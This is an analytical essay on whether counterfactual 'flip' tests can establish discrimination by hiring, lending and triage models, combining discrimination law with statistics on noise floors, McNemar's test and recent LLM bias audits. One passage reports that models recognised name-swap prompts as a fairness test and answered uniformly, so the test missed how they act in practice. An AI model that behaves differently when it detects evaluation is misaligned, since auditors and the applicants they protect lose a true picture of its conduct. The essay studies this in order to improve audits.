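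Much of the law concerns how a decision-maker treats people it believes to be of a certain kind. The Americans with Disabilities Act covers people whom an employer regards as having an impairment. In *Chief Constable of Norfolk v Coffey* (2019), the English Court of Appeal upheld a finding that a police force had directly discriminated against an officer with mild hearing loss. The force had refused her a transfer because it wrongly believed that her hearing would stop her from doing the job, and this belief mattered more than her actual condition.

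If perception is what counts, a test that changes the signs of race makes the right comparison. The test also works better on software than on people, because a résumé model receives only text and the tester knows exactly which signs it had, although a name may signal class as well as race. If the model gives a diploma less weight when Jamal holds it, the swap will pick that up as a flip. Kohler-Hausmann could rightly say that this is not the effect of race alone, but *Bostock* doesn't require race to act alone.

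Greiner and Rubin's approach does require care about what to hold fixed. In another case that Kohler-Hausmann describes, an expert analysed 20,059 traffic stops by a sheriff's office in North Carolina and compared what happened to Latino and other drivers. The judge objected, among other things, that the expert had not controlled for how drivers behaved towards the deputies. But the deputies saw the drivers' ethnicity before they judged that behaviour, so controlling for their judgement of it could hide the bias the expert was looking for.

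The same thing can happen with a hiring model that reads a recruiter's notes. If the recruiter met Jamal and wrote "abrasive", a tester who changes only his name to Greg is comparing him with a white man whom the recruiter also found abrasive. But the recruiter might never have used that word about a white man. In that case, the employer's decision would still depend on race, even if a lack of flips showed that the model didn't react to the name.

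The constructivist objection therefore does little to weaken a flip as evidence of discrimination. Someone who thinks race is a system of social meanings can still agree that a model shouldn't reject Jamal and accept Greg. The objection is much stronger against the claim that a model without flips doesn't discriminate.

### A model that has only the postcode

Suppose the invented lender drops its column for group membership but takes 15 points off anyone in one postcode where most residents are Black. A Black woman there scores 590 and needs 600. The model has no field for race, so the flip rate is zero.

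The adjusted test uses an estimate of where she would have lived if she had been white. Suppose the causal model gives a 70% chance that she would have lived somewhere else, in which case she would have scored 605. Her chance of approval rises from 0 to 0.7, so the lender's model does not satisfy the counterfactual fairness formula.

Her white next-door neighbour has the same finances and also scores 590. A court hearing a disparate treatment claim would probably regard him as an excellent comparator and conclude that the lender had treated them alike. An American lender that approved only her because of the adjustment would risk a claim from him.

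The adjusted comparison fits indirect discrimination better, and Alvarez and Ruggieri place it there. The lender can then defend its use of postcodes. Claimants may not need such an elaborate method, though. In *Essop v Home Office* (2017), Black and minority ethnic civil servants passed a promotion test less often than white ones, and nobody knew why. The UK Supreme Court held that the claimants didn't have to explain the gap. A borrower who can show that the postcode rule puts Black applicants at a disadvantage, and that it led to her being refused the loan, may not have to prove where she would otherwise have lived.

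Kohler-Hausmann would question this boundary. She argues that if segregation is part of what race is in America, it makes no sense to say that a decision based on its results was caused by something other than race. Courts can still separate disparate treatment from disparate impact, but they would need a moral or practical reason to do so. This is a serious criticism of how judges explain the distinction, but it gives the woman in the postcode little help for now, since American courts still apply that distinction.

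### Who decides which features may stay

Nobody proposes to adjust every feature that sex or race affects. Income is one such feature, and a lender has to be able to consider it. Chockler and Halpern call the features that their test holds fixed "allowed" variables.

In their scheme, the bank asks a regulator to allow a variable and makes the kind of case that would justify a disparate impact in American law. It might use data to show that if it couldn't consider salaries, its decisions would be so poor that it would have to stop lending. The regulator decides, and people who think the result is discriminatory can challenge that choice in court. Chockler and Halpern acknowledge that this can be difficult, and give the example of a state government that prefers budget analysts from prestigious universities because their graduates have done well in the past, although the preference disadvantages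 African-American applicants. They say only that the government would need a strong case.

The regulator also has to check how the bank calculates an allowed variable. A bank permitted to convert foreign salaries into its own units could change the last digit of each salary to 0 for men and 1 for women. A salary of 87,325 would become 87,320 or 87,321, and the model could then discriminate by sex while using only the salary variable.

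Allowing a variable usually makes the test easier to pass. If sex affects a loan decision only through salary, the system fails when salary is disallowed and passes when it is allowed. But Chockler and Halpern show that the opposite can happen. Suppose every woman has a low salary and low impulsivity, every man has a high salary and high impulsivity, and the bank approves anyone with either a high salary or low impulsivity. The bank approves everybody, so changing an applicant's sex and everything that follows from it never changes the decision. If salary is allowed, however, the test changes a woman's sex but keeps her salary low. Changing her sex also makes her impulsivity high. The bank rejects the resulting low-paid, impulsive man, so the system fails because of a comparator unlike anyone in the population.

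The lender's model with the postcode rule passes only if postcode is allowed, because the woman's address then stays the same in both runs. A British court would weigh the lender's justification for the rule and could demand a less harmful way of predicting default. Under the Office of Legal Counsel's narrow reading of Title VII, an American employer with a similar rule would have to show little more than that postcodes help predict job performance.

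## Whether flips reflect the protected trait or noise

The arguments about comparators depend on the assumption that the tester's change explains any difference between the two runs of a flip test. That assumption is safe for the invented lender's scoring model, but not for a language model, which can change its answer between identical runs. Researchers who have measured this instability warn that some reported flips have nothing to do with race or sex, and that a model with a low flip rate can still treat groups differently.

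### How much randomness adds to the flip rate

Bellibatlu, Singh and colleagues (2026), in *Instability Floors*, worked out how many flips to expect from a model that is partly random. Take one résumé. Let *p* be its chance of acceptance with the name Jamal and *q* its chance with the name Greg, and suppose that each run is independent. The tester runs each version once. She sees a flip if the model accepts only Greg or only Jamal, so the expected flip rate is

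*q*(1 − *p*) + *p*(1 − *q*) = *p* + *q* − 2*pq*

If she runs the Jamal version twice instead, the two answers differ with probability 2*p*(1 − *p*). That is the instability floor for the Jamal version, and the floor for the Greg version is 2*q*(1 − *q*). The average of the two floors is

*p* + *q* − *p*² − *q*²

Subtracting this from the expected flip rate leaves *p*² + *q*² − 2*pq*, which is (*q* − *p*)². So

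expected flip rate = average floor + (*q* − *p*)²

In the warehouse example, the chance of acceptance was 0.40 for Jamal and 0.55 for Greg. The floors are then 0.48 and 0.495, which average 0.4875. Adding the square of the 0.15 difference, 0.0225, gives a flip rate of 0.51. The name lowers Jamal's chance of acceptance by 15 percentage points but adds only 2.25 points to the flip rate. If the name made no difference and both chances were 0.40, 48% of pairs would still flip.

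A single flip from a model like this is therefore very weak evidence. But a flip rate close to the floor is also weak evidence that the model is fair, because a 5-point penalty for a name would add a quarter of a point to the flip rate, which few audits could detect.

A large effect can even push the flip rate below the floor if the auditor measures the floor for only one of the two names. Suppose changing the name on Greg's résumé to a third name raises the chance of acceptance from 0.55 to 0.90. Two runs under Greg's name give different answers 49.5% of the time, while one run under each name gives different answers only 46% of the time.

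With the original numbers, the signed gap is 15 points, the full size of the effect, because pure noise is equally likely to favour either name and tends to cancel out. A tester using the signed gap needs roughly 170 pairs for an 80% chance of detecting this effect at the usual 5% significance level. If she compares the flip rate with the floor instead, she needs nearly 4,000 pairs, even if she already knows the floor exactly.

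Real effects can also cancel out in the signed gap. If a model marks women down for engineering jobs and men down for nursing jobs, the overall gap between men and women may be zero. To detect these effects, the tester has to calculate the gap separately for each kind of job, or run the same résumé many times under each name.

### Measured floors

Bellibatlu and colleagues measured how often a language model's medical decisions change when the input stays the same. They wrote 16 descriptions of invented patients and gave each one to the model ten times. Each run went through a series of steps and produced six yes-or-no decisions, such as whether to admit the patient or move them to intensive care. Ten runs make 45 pairs for each decision about each patient, or 4,320 pairs in total. The decision differed in 374 of those pairs, or 8.7%.

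The rate varied a lot between decisions, with 2.2% for moving a patient to intensive care and 17.9% for urging caution with controlled drugs. The model had no criteria for when to urge caution, so the vague question may explain some of that instability. An employer who asks a model whether a candidate is "a good fit" would probably see similar instability.

The model gave the same answer all ten times in 75 of the 96 combinations of patient and decision. The inconsistency in the other 21 is a problem for flip tests, because close cases are also where a name is most likely to change a decision. The lender's 12 flips all came from applicants within 4 points of the cut-off. With a language model, a single pair of runs would be least reliable for those applicants.

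Across six models, the floor ranged from 2.5% to 23.7%. The two smallest models of known size had the lowest and highest floors, so an auditor can't guess a model's floor from its size.

Most language models have a temperature setting, and testers can try to remove the randomness by setting it to zero, so that the model always picks the most likely next word. Bellibatlu and colleagues tried this on four models that ran on their own computer, and three of them then gave the same answer whenever a prompt was repeated. But a model that they reached through a commercial service still changed its answer in 2.3% of pairs. Such services process many customers' requests together, which causes tiny rounding differences that can change a close decision.

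Their small pilot shows how easily an auditor could mistake noise for a demographic effect. Describing the patient as a Black woman on Medicaid changed 6 of 24 decisions, but repeating the original description word for word changed 5 of 24. They write that without the repeat, the 6 flips would have looked like a first demographic finding. They later found that one prompt in the original runs had different wording, which invalidated some of these comparisons.

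### Comparing six groups at once

Many audits compare several groups at once, which creates another way to mistake noise for bias. Morla, Bellibatlu and colleagues (2026) found this mistake in an earlier draft of *AgentFairBench*. They had given each invented job candidate, borrower or patient six names, one for each combination of three racial groups and two sexes. They compared the gap between the highest and lowest of the six scores with the difference between two runs of an identical input. The gap was about 2.4 times as large, and they took this for a substantial disparity.

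Six random numbers usually spread further apart than two. The difference between two fair dice averages about 1.9, while the highest minus the lowest of six dice averages about 4.1. For scores with normally distributed noise, the average range is 2.534 standard deviations with six scores and 1.128 with two. The ratio of these averages is 2.25 even when the names have no effect, so the number of groups accounts for almost all of the apparent disparity.

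Flip rates inflate in the same way if the auditor counts a résumé as flipped whenever any of its six decisions differs from the others. Suppose a model has a 10% chance of accepting any résumé, whatever the name on it. Two runs will give different decisions 18% of the time, but six runs will include at least one differing decision 47% of the time. A fair test compares the flip rate across six names with the flip rate across six reruns of one name.

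Morla and colleagues then analysed 7,909 decisions by four models using a better test. If names don't matter, a candidate's six scores could have gone to the six names in any order. A computer can shuffle the scores thousands of times and count how often the group averages end up at least as far apart as they really were. The researchers ran this test on 34 combinations of model, type of decision and prompt. Four combinations, all in hiring, showed a difference that remained statistically significant after correction for the number of tests.

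The differences were small, 1.44 to 2.67 points on a 100-point scale, and the white male names had the lowest average in all four combinations. A shift of this size can still matter near a cut-off. In one combination, Claude Sonnet advanced 50% of the candidates with white male names and 64.6% of those with Black female names. But the study used only 24 candidate profiles and five names per group, so Morla and colleagues do not claim a general pattern.

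### The Gao audit and McNemar's test

Gao, Jiang and Yan (2026), in *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?*, ran a much larger hiring audit on 14 models. They created four pairs of candidates for each of 6,006 real advertisements for entry-level jobs in the United States, or 24,024 pairs in total. The candidates in each pair had the same education, work history, age and sex, but one had a distinctively Black name and the other a distinctively white one. The names came from well-known field experiments in which economists had sent fictitious applications to real employers. Each model saw one candidate at a time and had to answer "yes" or "no" to offering a phone interview.

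The oldest model, OpenAI's GPT-3.5-turbo from 2023, gave different answers in 1,396 of 24,024 pairs, a flip rate of 5.8%. It chose only the white-named candidate in 953 of these and only the Black-named one in 443. The difference of 510 pairs is a signed gap of 2.12 percentage points in favour of white names. Gao and colleagues note that this gap is larger than the 1.6-point gap in the most recent of those field experiments, which covered 108 large American companies.

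To check whether such a split could be chance, they used McNemar's test. It ignores every pair in which both candidates got the same answer, because those pairs contain no information about which name the model favoured. If the names make no difference, each remaining pair is like a coin toss, equally likely to favour either side. With *b* flips one way and *c* the other, the test statistic is

χ² = (|*b* − *c*| − 1)² / (*b* + *c*)

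Chance alone produces a value above 3.84 only about 5% of the time. For GPT-3.5-turbo the value is 509² / 1,396, or about 186. Tossing a coin 1,396 times would typically give about 698 heads, give or take about 19, and 953 is far outside that range.

By contrast, the earlier invented example of 30 flips one way and 20 the other gives 9² / 50, or 1.62, so that result could easily be chance.

An auditor can use McNemar's test without knowing the noise floor. If the names don't matter, noise should flip decisions equally often in each direction, however unstable the model is. The test assumes that the pairs are independent, but four pairs for the same job are not. Gao and colleagues therefore repeated the analysis with each job as a single unit and reached the same conclusions.

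None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured white names. Nine significantly favoured Black names, by 0.37 to 3.01 points, and the other four showed no clear gap. Testing 14 models will probably produce at least one false positive, and two of the nine results would not be significant under a stricter threshold that accounts for this. The pattern was similar for sex, with GPT-3.5-turbo favouring men by 1.92 points and most newer models favouring women, by up to 5.80 points.

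Gao and colleagues suggest that developers' later training methods reversed the bias. This is plausible, but the comparison includes only one earlier model.

The total number of flips suggests a different conclusion from the gap between the two directions. The table shows three of the models. For the two newer ones, the flips in each direction were calculated from the reported total and gap.

| Model | Flips | Flip rate | Only the white name accepted | Only the Black name accepted | Signed gap |
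|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 1,396 | 5.8% | 953 | 443 | 2.12 points for white names |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 3,643 | 15.2% | about 1,460 | about 2,183 | 3.01 points for Black names |
| Gemma-4-31B | 547 | 2.3% | about 193 | about 354 | 0.67 points for Black names |

Llama-3.1-8B favoured Black names more on average than any other model in the audit. Yet it rejected a Black-named candidate and accepted the identical white-named one about 1,460 times, compared with 953 times for GPT-3.5-turbo. If all of those flips reflect race rather than noise, a Black applicant has more reason to worry about Llama-3.1-8B than about GPT-3.5-turbo. White applicants could also complain about the 2,183 pairs in which Llama-3.1-8B rejected the white-named candidate and accepted the Black-named one, since *Ames* holds them to the same standard of proof as Black applicants.

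The audit can't settle whether each flip reflects the protected trait or noise. Gao and colleagues set the temperature to zero, treated the answers as deterministic and reported no reruns. But they accessed the models through commercial services, and the one such service that Bellibatlu and colleagues tested at zero temperature had a noise floor of 2.3%. That test used a different model and different decisions, but if Gemma-4-31B had a similar floor, noise alone could produce about as many flips as the audit found. The tilt towards Black names would still need another explanation, because noise is as likely to flip decisions in one direction as the other.

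### Audits that found no difference

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, fixed their main test before collecting data, so they could not choose a favourable analysis afterwards. They sent 40,726 requests about job applicants, borrowers and emergency patients to five recent models, changing only the names. The models rated people from 1 to 5, accepted or rejected them, or ranked four of them. None of the 36 planned comparisons between a minority group and white applicants showed a statistically significant difference after correction for multiple testing. In hiring, the models shortlisted about 56% of applicants, and the gap between Black and white names was 0.2 points, with a margin of error from 0.5 points in favour of white names to 0.2 points in favour of Black names.

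That range excludes an average gap across these five models as large as the gaps Gao and colleagues found in several newer models. Both audits could be right about what they tested, because they used different prompts and candidates, and Vohra and Ravikiran had only 12 profiles for each type of decision.

A null result is weak evidence if the test could not have detected an effect. To check whether their test could, Vohra and Ravikiran inserted disparities into some of the rankings. The analysis estimated an inserted disadvantage of half a position at 0.48 positions. It estimated a disadvantage of a tenth of a position at 0.08, but with too much uncertainty to distinguish it from zero. The audit could therefore detect large effects but might have missed small ones. It also compared averages, which could be equal even if many individual decisions flipped, because flips in opposite directions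 can cancel out.

Young and Matthews (2026), in *Do Large Language Models Show Racial and Sex Bias in Pain Management?*, tested whether models recommend less pain treatment for Black and Hispanic patients, a bias that studies of human doctors have repeatedly found. Their larger experiment covered 17 models in 24 configurations and varied the patient's race and sex, using either an explicit label or only a name. None of the 1,386 comparisons with a white man remained statistically significant after correction for multiple comparisons across the whole study. Six remained significant after a weaker correction within a single configuration, and all six favoured Black patients.

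They also measured the floor for every configuration. Changing the patient's identity altered the answer only slightly more often than asking the same question again with new randomness, by a median of 0.5 percentage points and at most 4.2. A real effect adds little to a flip rate, so this result on its own is weak evidence that identity had no effect. The average pain ratings are better evidence, because they differed little in every comparison. On 50 clinician-written cases, the largest difference was 0.17 points on a scale from 0 to 10. The results for opioids were less precise, and the first, smaller experiment could not exclude differences of about 20 percentage points.

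The choice of model affected the recommendation far more than the patient's race or sex did. For the same white male patient, one model recommended the high opioid dose in 6% of its responses and another in 93%. Patients have good reason to care about this difference, but discrimination law doesn't cover it unless the hospital chooses the model by race or sex.

The first experiment also shows why the floor and the flip rate need to come from the same kind of comparison. Many models accept a "seed", a number that fixes their random choices. Using the same seed for both versions of a case is like giving Greg and Jamal the same random number. For the model ministral-3, rerunning an identical case with a new seed changed the opioid decision 16.0% of the time. Changing the patient's name but keeping the seed changed it only 8.6% of the time, so comparing these two rates would misleadingly suggest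 that a new name made the model more consistent. Changing both the name and the seed changed the decision 18.9% of the time, and this is the rate to compare with the 16.0% floor. Keeping the seed is still useful where it works, but it made little or no difference for half of the configurations that accepted one.

### Audits with high flip rates

Six months earlier, Young and Matthews (2026), in *EQUITRIAGE*, had reported far more flips in emergency triage. They added invented first names to records of real visits to a Boston hospital, because the records had none. In 9,346 cases they switched the patient's sex and changed the name to match. Five models assigned each patient one of five levels of urgency. The level changed in 9.9% of pairs for the most stable model and in 43.8% for the least stable. A model has more ways to change its answer on a five-level scale than on a yes-or-no question,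 so these rates are not directly comparable with those from hiring audits.

Nemotron-3-Super had the highest flip rate, 43.8%, but it gave the less urgent level to the woman almost as often as to the man, whereas DeepSeek-V3.1 gave it to the woman 2.15 times as often. A hospital that ranked models by flip rate alone could easily choose a more biased one.

Gemini-3-Flash changed its answer in 11.7% of pairs but in only 0.4% of reruns of identical cases, so noise alone does not explain its flips. When Young and Matthews removed the patient's name, age and sex, Gemini's flip rate fell to 0.5%. Gemini's 0.4% rerun rate is not a reliable estimate of Nemotron's, because Bellibatlu and colleagues found that such rates differed ninefold between models.

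In *When Names Change Verdicts*, Basu and Chakraborty (2026) tested 11 models on short cases from ten fields, including hiring, lending and criminal sentencing. Their system, ICE-Guard, changes one supposedly irrelevant feature at a time. Changing names or other demographic details flipped 2.2% of decisions on average. Changing the prestige of a source or credential flipped 5.8%, and rewording the same facts more positively or negatively flipped 5.0%. Changing prestige flipped 22.6% of investment recommendations.

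As a baseline, Basu and Chakraborty made trivial changes to 300 other cases, such as replacing "significant" with "substantial", and estimated that these changes flipped about 5% of decisions. Changing demographic details flipped a smaller share in all ten fields, and they concluded that developers' safeguards against demographic bias are broadly effective.

They may be right, but the baseline doesn't establish it. By the arithmetic above, the expected flip rate for a change of name can't be lower than the average floor for the same cases. The observed rate of 2.2% is below the 5% baseline, which suggests that the control pairs measured something other than rerun noise on those cases, probably sensitivity to wording. If the true floor is 1%, a 2.2% flip rate could include a substantial effect of race. Even if the floor is 2.2%, smaller effects could go unnoticed. Basu and Chakraborty would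 need the direction of the flips to tell these possibilities apart.

### Why the audits disagree

Whether a flip reflects the protected trait or noise depends partly on how auditors signal race and sex, and their methods vary. In *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias*, Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues (2026) sent 14.8 million prompts to three models, asking for medical, salary and legal advice. They signalled the user's race with a first name, an explicit label, earlier conversations with a real user of that race, or African American dialect.

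They measured how much the cue changed the answer to each prompt. Black and white cues of the same type changed the answers in almost the same way, with an average correlation of 0.98, while different types of cue for the same race had a correlation of only 0.66. The way the prompt signalled race usually mattered more than which race it signalled. Names and earlier conversations mostly produced little difference between Black and white users, while dialect and explicit labels often produced a larger one. For GPT-5.2's legal advice, even the direction of the difference depended on the type of cue.

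A test that uses only names may therefore be adequate for software that reads résumés, where the name is often the most obvious cue, but not for a chatbot that interviews applicants, some of whom will write in dialect. *Fairness Is Not Enough*, a 2025 audit of résumé screening, notes that names signal not only race but also social class, region and when a family immigrated, and it treats its results as responses to all of these signals together.

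Résumés can still signal ethnicity after names are removed. Chen and Xiao (2026), in *Beyond the Name*, wrote résumés without names that were identical except for a final section about community work and interests. Nine models identified the intended ethnic background about 76% of the time on average, but the gap in suitability scores between minority and Anglo versions was less than 0.13 points out of 100.

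The same experiment shows how much the instructions matter. When Chen and Xiao had the models compare two résumés and forbade ties, the models selected minority candidates at only 0.39 times the rate of Anglo candidates. American regulators have traditionally treated a ratio below 0.8 as a warning sign. When the instructions allowed ties, seven of the nine models declared a tie in at least 94% of comparisons and the disparity disappeared. Chen and Xiao call the 0.39 ratio spurious, and it probably is as a measure of whether the models favor Anglo candidates. But if an employer's software forbids ties, its applicants face the same forced choice.

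Forced choices also depend on the order of the candidates. Rozado (2026), in *Fairness in AI Decisions About People*, asked 20 models to choose between a man and a woman for things like promotions and mortgages, and gave them each decision twice, with the sexes reversed the second time. The models chose the woman 56.4% of the time and the candidate who came first 57.2% of the time. In Vohra and Ravikiran's rankings, the effect of coming first was also about as large as the largest demographic effect, or larger. An auditor who always puts Greg before Jamal will find a bias in favour of Greg even if the model ignores names.

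Models may also recognise the test. Vohra and Ravikiran gave models four applications that were identical except for the names, and later asked what the request had been for. In 89% of free-text answers, the models described it as a fairness or bias test. They also ranked all four applications equally every time, so the test did not show how they would treat such applicants in practice. When the applications also differed in quality, only 2% of answers mentioned a fairness test. Testing one application at a time, as Gao and colleagues did, should reduce this problem because the model cannot compare the two versions.

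Some evidence suggests that flips are not just noise. *Small Changes, Big Impact* (2026) reports tests of 18 models on anonymised résumés with subtle cultural markers for eight groups. The models tended to rank the groups in a similar order, with agreement between 0.42 and 0.73 depending on the prompt, on a scale from 0 (no agreement) to 1 (complete agreement). Random variation in 18 separate models would not produce a shared order. The order might still reflect something in the markers other than ethnicity, for example if one group's typical hobby sounds more like leadership experience.

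### What a credible test needs

A tester who wants to know whether an employer's résumé model discriminates by race should start by running each version of each résumé several times unchanged. This measures how often noise alone flips the result for each name, for this model and this decision. She should mix the runs together rather than testing all the résumés with the name Greg on Monday and all those with the name Jamal on Tuesday, because commercial models can change without notice.

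She also needs several names for each group. In Young and Matthews's first pain experiment, one model seemed to rate every other group's pain slightly higher than white men's. The other groups' ratings averaged 0.133 points higher than those for one white male name, Greg Baker, but only 0.010 points higher than those for the other, Todd Walsh. An auditor who used only Greg Baker would have reported a pattern by race and sex that came mostly from one name.

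Swaps within a group address the same problem more directly. The tester changes Greg to Todd and Jamal to Darnell, and counts the flips. Suppose that 6% of decisions flip when she changes a white-sounding name to a Black-sounding one, and 5.5% flip when she changes one white-sounding name to another. Most of the flips then have little to do with race, even if the decision on an unchanged résumé flips in only 1% of reruns. The rerun floor alone wouldn't reveal this, because it only measures flips that happen when nothing changes. Vohra and Ravikiran built a similar check into their rankings by dividing people with names from the same racial group into arbitrary groups, to see how often their method found differences that couldn't be racial.

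The main result should come from a signed test such as McNemar's, with a correction if the tester compares many groups or models. If she uses each résumé several times, she must treat those pairs as related, as Gao and colleagues did for pairs that shared a job. She should select the résumés before seeing any results, ideally from the employer's real applicants. A pair found by searching thousands of inputs for a flip can show that flips are possible, but not how often they happen.

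A significant signed gap shows that the model treats groups differently on average, but not which applicants lost out. An individual claimant therefore also needs many runs of her own file under each name. A separate calculation is then needed to determine whether the result makes it more likely than not that she was denied the job because of her race.

The tester has to use the system as the employer does, with the same model version, instructions, candidate order and tie-breaking rule. Conversation history can also matter. In *Same Facts, Different Updates*, Gibson, Crosse and colleagues (2026) asked four models to divide treatment priority between two patients, then added a sentence about the patients' backgrounds. In half of the 32 combinations of model and background, the effect of the added sentence depended on whether the model could see its own earlier answer.

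Temperature is probably the easiest setting to get wrong, because setting it to zero looks like good scientific practice. If Jamal's chance of acceptance is 0.40 and Greg's is 0.55, a model at zero temperature will normally reject Jamal and accept Greg every time, so a 15-point disadvantage looks like a total ban. If the chances are 0.80 and 0.95, the same model accepts both, and the test shows no difference. But if the employer runs the model at its normal setting, Jamal's chance is 15 points lower than Greg's in both cases.

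## Whether near-universal flips make every model unlawful

A tester with enough time can find a flip in almost any model. If a single flip proves discrimination, almost every model discriminates, and an employer can't stay within the law by choosing its software carefully. Judges are unlikely to accept that conclusion, but they would need a reason to reject it. A flip's value as evidence depends largely on how the tester found it. She may have examined real applicants close to the cut-off, searched through invented ones, or repeated a test on an unstable model until the answer changed.

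### Why a small effect still catches someone

The invented lender's 4-point deduction cost 12 applicants their loans. They all scored between 596 and 599, which works out at 3 applicants for each point just below the cut-off, and 3 × 4 = 12. More generally,

expected flips = applicants per point near the cut-off × size of the effect in points

This is an approximation, because applicants aren't spread perfectly evenly. If the trait affects some applicants more than others, the tester should use the average effect near the cut-off.

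Any nonzero effect will flip someone's decision if enough people apply. Suppose the model deducted only a hundredth of a point. For 1,000 applicants the formula gives 0.03 flips, so there would probably be none, but a national lender with a million similar applicants should expect 30. Training rarely produces an effect of exactly zero, because a model usually fits the old decisions slightly better when it gives even a useless feature a tiny weight. Some training methods do drop weak features, but a trait linked to past discrimination may not be weak.

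The number of flips also depends on the cut-off. Another lender might make the same 4-point deduction but set its cut-off at 500 points, where there is only one applicant for every two points on the scale. It should expect 2 flips instead of 12, although it treats group B no better.

In *Counterfactual, Per-Decision Bias Auditing for Automated Hiring*, Barach (2026) counted flips among real people's records. He trained a simple model on Adult, a public set of American census records, to predict who earned more than $50,000, and treated a positive prediction as a decision to advance a job applicant. The model could use sex, race and whether the person was 40 or over. He then changed all three traits to those of the group he treated as privileged, and rescored each of 14,653 people.

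The decision flipped for 8.0% of them, or about 1,170 people. But only 0.90% of the whole group, about 130 people, were applicants whom the model had rejected and would have advanced if their traits had been different. The other people whose decisions flipped had benefited from their traits. Age probably explains many of these flips, because the audit treated people aged 40 or over as disadvantaged, although older people in the census data more often had high incomes. Under *Cline*, federal age discrimination law wouldn't stop an employer from favouring older people.

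When Barach changed only race in COMPAS, a set of American criminal records, the two numbers were much closer, with 2.7% of decisions flipping and 2.65% harming someone. He built both models himself, so we can't learn much from the rates about commercial hiring software, but they show that a flip rate can overstate the number of possible claimants about ninefold or hardly at all.

Barach's results also confirm how much the cut-off matters. When he ranked the Adult decisions only by their closeness to it, a flipped decision ranked above an unflipped one 88% of the time. When he ranked them by how much of the model's reasoning came from protected traits, the figure was 27%, worse than guessing. An applicant far below the cut-off can lose many points because of her sex without this changing the outcome.

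### Searching for a witness pair

A tester who has no real applicants, or finds no flips among them, can search for a witness pair, meaning two valid inputs that differ only in the protected trait and receive different decisions. *Concolic Testing on Individual Fairness of Neural Network Models* (Huang, Hong and Yu, 2025) searched for such pairs in 25 small neural networks that predicted things like income and credit risk.

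The method relies on each unit in the middle of the network being either on or off for a given input. Once the pattern of on and off units is fixed, the calculation is just linear arithmetic, so a program called a solver can check whether any input with that pattern would change the decision. If none would, the search moves on to another pattern.

The tool PyCT starts from an existing record and looks for a different value of the protected trait that changes the result. Huang and colleagues also built PyFair, which joins two copies of the network. Both copies receive the same unprotected features but different values for the protected trait, and a solver looks for any input on which their decisions differ. In a toy network with two features, the first protected, PyFair found that (1, 2) and (0, 2) got different decisions.

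PyCT found a witness pair in 23 of the 25 networks. Fairify, an older tool, found pairs in 19 networks, including one of the two that PyCT missed, so together the tools found pairs in 24.

When Huang and colleagues instead drew records at random and changed the trait, only 0% to 2.48% of decisions flipped, depending on the network. Six networks had a sampled rate of zero, yet five of them had a witness pair. For one of these five, PyCT searched 590 records and made about 147,000 solver queries over ten hours to find the pair. If that network rejected someone, changing the trait would very probably not have changed the decision.

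Searches succeed so often partly because there are so many possible inputs. *Causally Perturbed Fairness Testing* (Du and Chen, 2025) used eight datasets, in which the number of possible inputs ranged from 9.2 million to 4.13 quadrillion. If only one in a trillion of those 4.13 quadrillion inputs flipped, there would still be more than 4,000 for a search to find.

Retraining doesn't solve the problem either. Huang and colleagues examined a network with a sampled flip rate of 9.33% and three versions of it retrained with other researchers' methods to reduce bias. The retrained versions had rates of 1.00% to 2.61%, but PyFair found a witness pair in each. Similarly, in *Uncovering Discrimination Clusters*, Akash, Kumar and colleagues (2025) reduced the number of discriminatory inputs that another search tool found in one network only from 2,245 to about 770.

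These are substantial improvements for the people the models judge. If liability depended only on whether a witness pair existed, these improvements would not count, and a developer would have little reason to reduce the flip rate from 9% to 1%.

All 25 networks in the searches took the protected trait as an input, so the high success rate doesn't carry over to models that don't. The inputs the searches found also may not resemble any applicant. PyFair can generate every feature in a record, and Huang and colleagues warn that the solver may return combinations outside the intended data if the tester doesn't specify which values are valid. Even valid values can form unlikely combinations, such as a 19-year-old with a doctorate and three dependants, and a lender could reasonably object that no such person had applied.

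Some tools also define discrimination more loosely. Du and Chen count a pair as discriminatory even when it differs in both the protected trait and one closely related feature. If a model rejects a single 25-year-old and accepts a married 45-year-old, that pair doesn't show whether age or marriage made the difference. A court should check what a tool counts as discrimination before relying on its total.

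### Repeating the test until it flips

A model that is partly random will flip eventually even if the trait has no effect on it. Bellibatlu and colleagues found that their medical model disagreed with itself in 8.7% of pairs with identical inputs. If each flip test has an 8.7% chance of producing a flip by accident, and the tests are independent, the chance of at least one flip in fifty tests is

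1 − (1 − 0.087)⁵⁰ ≈ 0.99

For the most stable of the model's six decisions, which changed in 2.2% of pairs, the chance would still be 67%.

Fifty tests of one person's file are different from fifty tests of different files, because some files are clear cases and others are not. Morla and colleagues give a formula for repeated tests of a single file. If the model accepts the file with probability *p*, whatever name is on it, the chance that *k* runs do not all agree is 1 − *pᵏ* − (1 − *p*)ᵏ. The table applies this to a tester who tries 6 or 50 names on the same résumé:

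| Chance of acceptance under any name | At least one different answer in 6 runs | At least one different answer in 50 runs |
|---|---|---|
| 90% | 47% | 99.5% |
| 99% | 6% | 39% |
| 99.9% | 0.6% | 5% |

A tester who tried 50 names and showed a court only the two that got different answers would have hidden the most important fact about her evidence, which is how many names she tried. The applicant's name might have had nothing to do with his rejection, because running the system again with the same name could have changed the answer too. Such flips therefore don't establish but-for causation for anyone. If the network is deterministic, however, two inputs that differ only in the trait and get different decisions do at least prove that the trait affects its decisions on some inputs.

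### The case against tolerating any flips

A company might answer that its model flips very few decisions, or that the flips balance out between groups. American employment law gives this defense little support. *The Unfinished Mission of Title VII* (2022) quotes the statute's ban on refusing to hire "any individual" because of "such individual's" race, color, religion, sex or national origin. Each of the 130 people harmed by Barach's model would have lost something, and they wouldn't be helped by the fact that the model had treated 99% of people no worse because of their traits.

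The best authority is the United States Supreme Court's *Connecticut v. Teal* (1982). Connecticut considered candidates for permanent jobs as welfare supervisors only if they passed a written exam. About 54% of Black candidates passed, roughly two-thirds the rate for white candidates. Winnie Teal and three other Black employees failed, although they had been doing the job provisionally for almost two years. They sued, arguing that the exam disproportionately excluded Black candidates and had little to do with the job.

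Shortly before the trial, the state promoted 11 of its 48 Black candidates (22.9%) and 35 of its 259 white ones (13.5%). It argued that this "bottom line", which favoured Black candidates overall, was a complete defence. The Court disagreed by five votes to four. Justice Brennan wrote that Congress had never meant to let an employer discriminate against some employees merely because it treated other members of their group well.

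*Teal* was a disparate-impact case about a pass-fail exam, so it doesn't directly govern a flip test. But its reasoning arguably applies even more strongly to disparate treatment. Justice Powell objected in dissent that disparate-impact law concerns groups, whereas disparate treatment concerns how the employer treated an individual. A rejected applicant could therefore cite both the majority and the dissent to argue that the model's average is irrelevant.

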